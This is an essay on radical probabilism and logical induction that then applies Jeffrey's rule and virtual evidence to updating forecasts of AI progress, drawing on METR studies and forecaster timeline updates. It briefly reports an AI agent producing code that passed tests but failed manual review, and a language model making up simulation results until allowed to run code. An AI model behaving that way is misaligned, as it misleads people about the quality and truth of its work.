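Demski also points out that any change of belief, except raising a credence from zero, is a Jeffrey update on a fine enough partition. Jeffrey thought such partitions were useless, and Demski grants that there may be no point in describing changes this way. Still, it follows that an update is fluid only relative to a partition. For example, seeing the shade of a jelly bean violates rigidity on the partition "green, not green" but may satisfy it on a partition by shade.

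### What still constrains a fluid update

Almost any single change of mind can be rational on this view, so the constraints apply to expectations and to long sequences of changes.

One is conservation of expected evidence, which requires a present credence to equal the expected value of one's future credence. Suppose someone has credence .6 in a conjecture but expects her credence tomorrow to average .5. A bettor sells her a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the conjecture is true. He also pays her 50 cents for a promise to pay him $q tomorrow, where q is her credence then. Tomorrow she pays him $q as promised, and he buys back the ticket for $q, which she then considers a fair price. These payments cancel, so she loses 10 cents whatever q turns out to be. The bettor only needs to know the average she expects.

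This argument also applies to some cases where its conclusion is wrong. Someone about to take a drug that will convince her she can fly should expect a much higher credence tomorrow, and similar bets would cost her money, but it would be silly to raise her credence today. Demski answers that a radical probabilist trusts a good process of reasoning, not just whatever she happens to believe next. When a reader asked how this follows from the axioms, he conceded that it doesn't, and called it the sensible interpretation of them. So we can't use the ban on Dutch books alone to distinguish belief changes caused by thinking from those caused by a drug.

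Convergence requires that a person's credence eventually settle on a value. If her credence falls below .4 infinitely often and rises above .6 infinitely often, a bettor can buy a ticket from her at 40 cents, sell it back at 60, and repeat this forever. She might stop wavering just after he buys, so this is not a Dutch book in the usual sense. But he is risking 40 cents for an unlimited profit, and logical induction counts that as exploitation.

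Strict conditionalization doesn't guarantee convergence. In Demski's example, a Bayesian believes a coin lands heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with credence 1/2 in each, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds on the 2/3 hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

| Heads minus tails | Credence that the coin lands heads 2/3 of the time |
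|---|---|
| −5 | .03 |
| −1 | .33 |
| 0 | .50 |
| 1 | .67 |
| 5 | .97 |
| 10 | .999 |

With a fair coin, this difference is a random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often. Each time it does, her credence is back at .5 and the next flip moves it by 1/6, so it never converges. Between returns she can become very confident in a false hypothesis. After 10,000 flips, one side is usually ahead by more than 30, which puts her odds on a false hypothesis above a billion to one. Her predictions are also worse than if she had stayed at .5. Her logarithmic penalty would then have been 1 bit per flip, but it averages about 1.085 bits when she is nearly sure of either bias.

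She could reply that she gave the fair coin probability zero, so she doesn't mind behaving badly in a world she is certain she isn't in. By her own probabilities, her credence will converge with probability 1. Demski answers that the real world is never on the list, because a reasoner can't contain a complete model of a world that includes reasoners like itself. (Two perfect predictors can't play rock-paper-scissors against each other.)

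Adding a fair coin to the list fixes this case. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), handles any fixed bias. But suppose the coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on. Laplace's estimate is .86, .19, .83 and .17 at the ends of the first four runs, and it swings between about 5/6 and 1/6 forever. Demski isn't sure whether adding more hypotheses could eventually handle every such counterexample. With a good list of hypotheses, conditioning usually settles down, but the rule itself doesn't guarantee it.

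The last constraint is calibration, which means that about 80% of the events to which someone gives a probability of 80% should happen. If 90% of them happen, a bettor who buys tickets from her at 80 cents gains about 10 cents per ticket in the long run. Conditioning doesn't guarantee calibration either. The Bayesian with the fair coin usually gives one side a probability of nearly 2/3, but that side comes up only half the time.

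### A market in mathematical sentences

Logical induction turns these betting arguments into a single definition. The definition uses an imaginary stock market where a share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence in a sentence on day n is the price she lists for its shares that day, between 0 and 1, and she has to buy or sell at that price.

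Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems. In the paper's standard example, by day n it has output every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

The traders are computer programs. On day n, a trader produces a strategy that sets how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. It must compute the strategy in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n. The strategy must also be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in price can't cause a sudden jump in the number of shares traded.

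A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day risks only a limited amount before the proof appears, and gains 50 cents a day afterwards. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or disprove. Suppose neither A nor B is provable, but "A or B" is. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5, and once a proof of "A or B" appears, the shares are together worth at least $10.

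A reasoner could not meet the ordinary ban on Dutch books here, since a bettor who knows one mathematical fact that the reasoner doesn't can make a sure profit. Logical inductors only have to avoid being exploited by traders with limited computing time and limited losses.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every such deductive process, by constructing one:

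1. List all the traders. The algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial time limit, and a program that runs over its limit makes no trade that day. The kth trader joins the market on day k.
2. Give them budgets. For every whole number of dollars b, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader and scales down its orders whenever they could push its total losses past b.
3. Pool their orders. The copy of trader k with budget b gets weight 2^(−k−b). If some trader could exploit the market, its losses would have a floor, so some budget would never restrict it, and the pool would exploit the market too.
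4. Find prices at which the pool can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, the pool never gets more than $1 ahead. It therefore doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any trader in it.

An example with a single sentence shows why the prices in step 4 exist. Let the sentence's price be p, and suppose one trader orders .9 − p shares while another, with twice the weight, orders .6 − p. The pool's order is (.9 − p) + 2(.6 − p) = 2.1 − 3p. This is zero when p is .70, so at that price the pool buys nothing and can't win anything.

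With many sentences, each order can depend on all the prices, so the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It applies the theorem to a function that raises each price by the number of shares the pool would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. The function is continuous, so by the theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the pool buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, and neither kind of trade can make a profit. The algorithm finds a close enough approximation to these prices by brute-force search.

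A trader's trades must vary continuously with prices. Take a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price from 50 cents up, the trader would profit at every price.

### What follows from the criterion

Prices converge, by the argument about buying low and selling high. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. A program could get theorems and contradictions right in the limit just by giving everything probability 0 and switching to 1 whenever it found a proof. Logical inductors do better because they learn patterns before the proofs are found. If some fast procedure generates a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if its proof won't appear until much later. The paper compares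 this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones. When there is no usable pattern, as presumably with remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10%.

Prices are also non-dogmatic: the limiting price of a sentence is 0 only if the axioms refute it, and 1 only if they prove it. Suppose a trader spends 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it drops below 1/4, and so on, so that he never spends more than $1 in total. If the price went to zero, he would collect unlimited shares in a sentence that might be true, since no theorem rules it out.

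Conditioning all of a logical inductor's prices on a sentence B produces a logical inductor for the original axioms plus B. Strict conditionalization is therefore still a good way to add an axiom, although the market doesn't update its prices from day to day by conditioning.

A form of self-trust also holds. In the long run, today's price matches the market's expected price for a later day. Roughly, today's price conditional on the later price being above 95% is at least about 95%.

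Demski considers a stronger condition: one's credence in X, given that one's later credence in X will be y, should be exactly y. Skyrms proved this condition in his version of radical probabilism, but it fails for a sentence such as "my later credence in this sentence will be below .5." If the later credence will be exactly .5, the sentence is false, so one's credence in it given that fact should be 0. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by letting their conditions apply gradually, as if one could read the later credence only to limited precision. Given a later credence extremely close to .5, a logical inductor's credence in the sentence is about .5.

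### How close is this to Jeffrey?

The link between logical induction and radical probabilism is Demski's interpretation. The 2016 paper names the Dutch book arguments of Ramsey, de Finetti and others as a key inspiration, along with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. It cites Jeffrey on a different matter, the problem of how old evidence, such as the long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, can support a theory that someone thinks of later.

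Demski is right that the market's daily price changes look like fluid updates, since they don't come from conditioning on an observation and needn't be predictable from earlier prices. But Jeffrey required credences to be coherent at every moment, and logical inductors are guaranteed to be coherent only in the limit. On day 17, for example, the price of "A and B" could be 12% while the price of B is 1%. Someone could even set every price on day 23 to zero, and the sequence would still count as a logical inductor, because changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion.

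Logical induction also differs from Jeffrey's account in the evidence it uses. Jeffrey's typical case is a glimpse, such as seeing cloth by candlelight, that makes no proposition certain, whereas the deductive process publishes correct theorems. Logical induction therefore supports Jeffrey's claim that beliefs can change rationally without an observation to condition on, but it offers little guidance on how to update on uncertain observations.

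### Could a Bayesian condition on the message instead?

One of Demski's readers defended strict conditionalization with the example of a burglar alarm. A neighbor calls to say that the alarm went off. The homeowner is certain that she received the call, so she can treat the call itself as the evidence, judge how probable it would be if the alarm had gone off and if it hadn't, and condition on it. She gets the same answer as with virtual evidence.

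Demski objects that her model must then cover everything that could go wrong between the alarm and her memory, and that it will always leave something out. That is true of all models, though, and for calls and cameras the reader's argument seems stronger. Demski's main reply, which he calls his real crux, concerns logical induction. The new prices balance all the traders' orders, and there is no earlier event whose likelihoods one could have looked up. As with the look of the cloth, one can only construct such an event afterwards, from the new credences.

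Another Bayesian option is to treat each axiom as an observation. One could start with Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable way of predicting a sequence, and condition on more axioms of Peano arithmetic each day. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that this fails because the universal prior's probability for the first n axioms shrinks to zero as n grows, so the conditional probabilities may be poorly behaved. Logical inductors keep the probability of the first n axioms above a fixed positive number. The failure of the universal prior doesn't rule out every Bayesian treatment of logical uncertainty, and the dogmatic probabilist in Demski's dialogue still hopes for one, though he can't supply it.

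### Limits in practice

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It searches for prices by brute force and has no method for choosing which questions are worth thinking about. Its guarantees concern the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. The logical induction criterion permits absurd credences on any finite number of days, so someone can't use it to tell whether her credence today is reasonable.

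Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can be non-dogmatic, coherent even in a weak sense, and also guaranteed to approach certainty in every true generalization as it checks more cases. Logical inductors lack the third property. For any specified proof length, they come to assign high probability to the claim that no proof of that length will reveal a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, but their credence that Peano arithmetic is consistent stays below 1.

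Demski recommends conditioning as usual in ordinary cases, while noticing changes of mind that conditioning doesn't describe. One example is losing confidence in a model because it predicts badly, without having a better one to switch to. He also suggests a weaker substitute for rigidity. Suppose someone will find out by Friday whether E is true. Her present credence in H given E should equal the credence in H that she expects, on average, to have on Friday if E turns out to be true. Thinking it over may lead her to a different credence, but she shouldn't be able to predict whether it will be higher or lower.

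## Updating forecasts of AI progress on ambiguous signals

People who forecast AI progress rarely observe the thing they care about. They read that a company's engineers feel more productive, or that an outside evaluator thinks research at one lab has sped up, and must decide how much to change their forecasts for next year. Most do this informally. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen fairly good arguments that AI systems might complete eight-hour software tasks about half the time by August 2025. They fell short of that, but the length of task they could complete was doubling roughly every 135 days, compared with every 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but not much faster.

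No AI forecaster seems to have published an update that uses Jeffrey's rule or virtual evidence by name, so the procedure below is a suggestion for applying them, not a description of current practice.

### A procedure and an invented example

1. Name the fact that the signal bears on most directly, and call it E. It is usually narrower than H, the event to be forecast.
2. Judge the signal's likelihood ratio for E against not-E.
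3. Multiply the old odds on E by this ratio to get a new credence in E.
4. Take the forecasts of H given E and given not-E, written down before the signal arrived, and average them using the new credences as weights.
5. Check whether the signal also gives a reason to change those conditional forecasts, and whether it comes from a source already counted.

Steps 2 and 3 are virtual evidence, and step 4 is Jeffrey's rule.

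The numbers in this example are made up. Let E be "AI is already greatly speeding up research at one lab" and H be "AI can replace the best AI researchers by the end of 2027". A forecaster has credence .4 in E. She gives H a probability of .6 if E is true and .2 if it isn't, so her credence in H is (.4)(.6) + (.6)(.2) = .36. Then she reads a report that she thinks is three times as probable if E is true as if it is false. Her odds on E go from 2:3 to 2:1, and her credence in H becomes (.67)(.6) + (.33)(.2) = .47.

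| | Credence in E | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | .40 | .36 |
| After the report | .67 | .47 |
| If she also counts a retelling of it as new evidence | .86 | .54 |
| If she treats E as certain | 1 | .60 |

The last two rows show mistakes that are easy to make. Once the report is out, journalists will write about it whether or not E is true, so a news story that only retells it has a likelihood ratio of 1.

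The likelihood ratio depends heavily on how often the signal would appear if E were false. The AI evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, and judged that a survey of how staff used the company's models gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the coarse questions, the framing, and earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. If staff would give much the same answers whether or not E is true, the ratio is close to 1 and the forecast should barely change.

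Suppose the forecaster also learns from the report that the lab plans to pause its largest training runs for a year. Rigidity fails on the partition "E, not E", because H is now less probable given E than before. The forecaster can fix this by splitting E in two.

| | Credence before | Credence after | Chance of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great speed-up, no pause | .32 | .13 | .7 |
| Great speed-up, then a pause | .08 | .53 | .2 |
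| No great speed-up | .60 | .33 | .2 |

Her credence in H starts at .36, as before, but falls to .27 after the report, even though her credence in E still rises to .67. If she had kept the coarser partition, she would have raised her credence in H to .47.

### Programmers' output

Studies of AI's effect on programmers are among the most common signals, and at first sight they contradict each other.

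In early 2025 METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They took 19% longer on the tasks where METR let them use AI. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to discount self-reports. METR (2025) also ran an AI agent on a few of the trial's tasks and found that its code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review.

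In a follow-up METR reported in February 2026, developers who returned from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, since some developers had refused to take part or held back tasks to avoid working without AI.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09.

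Some of that increase would have happened anyway, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is a factor of 1.46. When they averaged the effect into a single step at adoption, the gain was 42%. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI reduced this to 14% and 18%. Neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level, though both methods tend to understate an effect that grows with use.

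The changes got larger and the share that developers later reverted stayed flat, so developers weren't just splitting work into smaller pieces. But the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. He and colleagues say that none of their checks measures the value of the added code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

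How much this evidence should move the forecaster in the example depends on which claim she puts in step 1. The evidence is strong for "AI tools now increase the number of code changes at a keen, well-funded company" and a good deal weaker for "AI makes companies produce much more useful software". It is weaker still for E, the claim about research at one lab, because programmers at ordinary companies could have become more productive without any great speed-up in AI research.

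A 46% gain in pull requests is far smaller than the speed-up in researchers' labor needed to double the overall pace of AI progress through software alone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the speed-up required. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic progress would have to be 2 to 3 times as fast. Algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments as well as researchers' labor. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. The requirement grows as the easy ideas run out, perhaps to 10 times.

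The forecaster can quantify this by adding an intermediate claim, F, that AI tools make ordinary programmers much more productive. Suppose she has credence .7 in F, and gives E a probability of .5 if F is true and about .17 if it isn't, which again makes her credence in E .4. A study that favors F by 5:1 raises her credence in F to .92, but raises her credence in E only to .47 and in H only to .39. The study therefore favors E, the claim about the lab, by only about 1.35:1.

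### A twofold speed-up at one lab

In November 2026 forecasters got a signal that bears directly on E, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on eleven weeks of work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

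METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on an internal index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyze the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR put the factor at about 2 but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

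The likelihood ratio for this report is hard to judge because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. An outsider can't weigh that evidence directly, but can ask how likely METR, having seen it, would have been to reach this conclusion if AI were not greatly speeding up the research.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about the automation of AI research, responded within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about what one gets by crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team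 of the best human researchers working without AI. Before the report, the most bullish of them had given even odds of one arriving before 2029.

In one method, they took their existing computer model of AI progress, kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, and checked when the superhuman researcher arrived in those futures. The median arrival date was February 2027. This is strict conditionalization, since it treats the 1.7 as certain. To apply Jeffrey's rule, they could have repeated the exercise for speed-ups of, say, 1.2, 1.7 and 2.5, and averaged the resulting probabilities, weighted by their credence in each speed-up. They also used several other methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

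The prior is the larger difficulty. Even the most aggressive version of their model, made less than three months earlier, had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more below 4%. Starting from 4%, reaching even odds takes a likelihood ratio of 24:1, and a ratio of 10:1 would only raise the probability to 29%. A report with METR's error bars probably does not justify a ratio of 24:1. So if that 4% had been the forecasters' real credence, treating 1.7 as settled would have been an overreaction.

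But Lifland and colleagues didn't treat the 4% as final. They spent part of the update asking why their model had been wrong, and considered changing both its parameters and its structure. That is a reasonable response to a surprise, and a filter on the old model can't do it. If the model is wrong about how fast AI speeds up research, its forecasts conditional on a 1.7-fold speed-up may also be wrong, so rigidity is in doubt where the filter relies on it. This looks like what Demski calls a fluid update.

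Their forecast also leaves out the chance of a deliberate slowdown, though they call for a pause in the same post. An unconditional forecast would have to include that chance.

Everyone else was relying on sources that were not independent. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding on the day it came out. Two weeks later, Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) collected the timelines that several well-known forecasters had revised in response to it. The news story, the AI Futures update and the list of revised timelines mostly repeated METR's report, plus whatever independent judgment each forecaster added, so someone who saw all three might think there was more evidence than there was.

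### Do forecasters update too little?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, updated only slightly on METR's report and argued that anyone who needed a major update had made a mistake earlier. Six weeks before, the documentation for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model had included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5.

A big update is a mistake only if the evidence available beforehand made the news predictable. Someone who gives an event a probability of 4% should still be badly surprised one time in twenty-five. In this case, the earlier evidence was mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised that figure to about 75% in July. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration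 either.

In *Predictable Updating About AI Risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith argues that many people should be more worried about AI now, because they expect more capable systems to arrive and can tell that they will feel much more worried when they see them. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, which also limits how likely a large update can be. Someone whose credence in a catastrophe is 1% can't consistently give more than a 2% chance that their credence will ever reach 50%.

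The principle restricts only the average of a forecaster's possible future forecasts, though, so she can predict the direction of her next update and still be consistent. Suppose she is at .80 and gives a 90% chance to moving up to .85 next month and a 10% chance to dropping to .35. The average is (.9)(.85) + (.1)(.35) = .80, which matches her current forecast. The AI Futures Project moved toward shorter timelines three times in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) brought one author's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and the largest change came in November. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this pattern is very little evidence of bias.

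Scores across many forecasters are more informative. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

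Todd was more bullish than most, but he still forecast only 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, for the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September. He gives two main reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast about halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step on a logarithmic curve as a rise from 10% to 20%.

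Getting the logarithmic curve wrong is the only clear error of the two. It makes the forecasts too low even given the right trend, so better updating about the trend would not have fixed it. If the two trends really were equally probable, a forecast halfway between them was sensible, though it was bound to miss in the same direction on nearly every question. Ten benchmarks that all rise with the same trend test a forecaster much less than ten independent questions would.

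### A test based on how much credences move

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) offers a test for Bayesian updating that doesn't require knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. It measures the uncertainty in a credence p by p(1 − p), which is largest at .5 and zero at 0 or 1, and movement by the sum of the squared changes in credence. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

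Let p be today's credence and q tomorrow's, and let uncertainty be p − p² today and q − q² tomorrow. If q averages p, the expected value of (q − p)² equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The expected value of (q − p)² is the average of q² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty is p − p² minus the average of q − q², which is the same quantity because p and the average of q cancel.

A forecaster who starts at 40% and follows the question until it resolves should therefore have an expected movement of (.4)(.6) = .24. If she doesn't move until the answer arrives, her movement is .6² = .36 when the event happens and .4² = .16 when it doesn't, which gives an expected value of (.4)(.36) + (.6)(.16) = .24. If her credence instead goes 40, 70, 40, 70, 40, 100, her movement is 4(.09) + .36 = .72, three times the expected amount. An average that high over many such questions would mean that she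 overreacts to news, while an average well below .24 would mean that she reacts too little.

One path proves little, because the theorem concerns averages. Movement can't be negative, so an average of .24 guarantees only that a total of .72 or more occurs at most a third of the time. The forecaster might also have received strong evidence that really did point in opposite directions. To use the test on AI forecasts, one would want many resolved questions with a full history of credences, and the questions would have to depend on more than one underlying trend.

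### Handing the updating to a language model

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three language models for probabilities of related future events. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the answers were open to a Dutch book in almost every combination of model and probability law. Within a single chat, the share dropped to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4 31B.

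Filbry and colleagues also had models identify invented proteins from experimental results, with all the relevant probabilities supplied. The models' updates were far from Bayes' rule without step-by-step reasoning, but recent models followed the rule almost exactly when they reasoned step by step. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results until the researchers let it run code, after which it matched the ideal Bayesian.

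In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) studied older and smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. Larger models were more consistent with Bayes' theorem, but all of them updated too little. In the ten tabulated models, the log odds changed by only 30% to 48% of what the model's own likelihoods implied.

So a forecaster who uses a language model for the arithmetic should keep all her questions in one conversation and let the model run code. Neither study tested how a model handles a report that may be unreliable, where the hard part is estimating the likelihood ratio.

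### The case against formal updating

One objection is that the likelihood ratios are guesses. In the invented example, the forecaster chose 3:1 and ended with a credence of .47 in H. Another reasonable person with the same other inputs could have chosen 1.5:1 and ended at .40, or 6:1 and ended at .52. The forecasts of H given E and given not-E are guesses too, so calculating the result to two decimal places can make it look more precise than it is.

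Still, forecasters can avoid some mistakes without knowing the exact ratio. A retelling of a report adds almost no evidence beyond the report itself, and an uncertain report doesn't justify forecasting as if E were certain. Writing the steps down also shows where two people disagree, which they can't tell from their final forecasts alone. One may think METR's report is weak evidence of a speed-up, while the other accepts the speed-up but doubts that it leads to automated researchers by 2027.

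The objection that the right hypothesis may be missing is harder to answer. "E" and "not E" cover every possibility, but the forecaster's .2 for H given not-E reflects only the ways she imagined E being false. For instance, progress might look fast in METR's benchmark figures because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, a possibility few outsiders would have listed in advance. She can set aside some credence for "something I haven't thought of", but she can't say how probable the report would be in that case, so step 2 has no input. The AI Futures forecasters were in this position in November, when the result fell in the top 4% of their model's range. They had to decide how much to keep trusting the model, and they couldn't have used Jeffrey's rule or virtual evidence to work that out.
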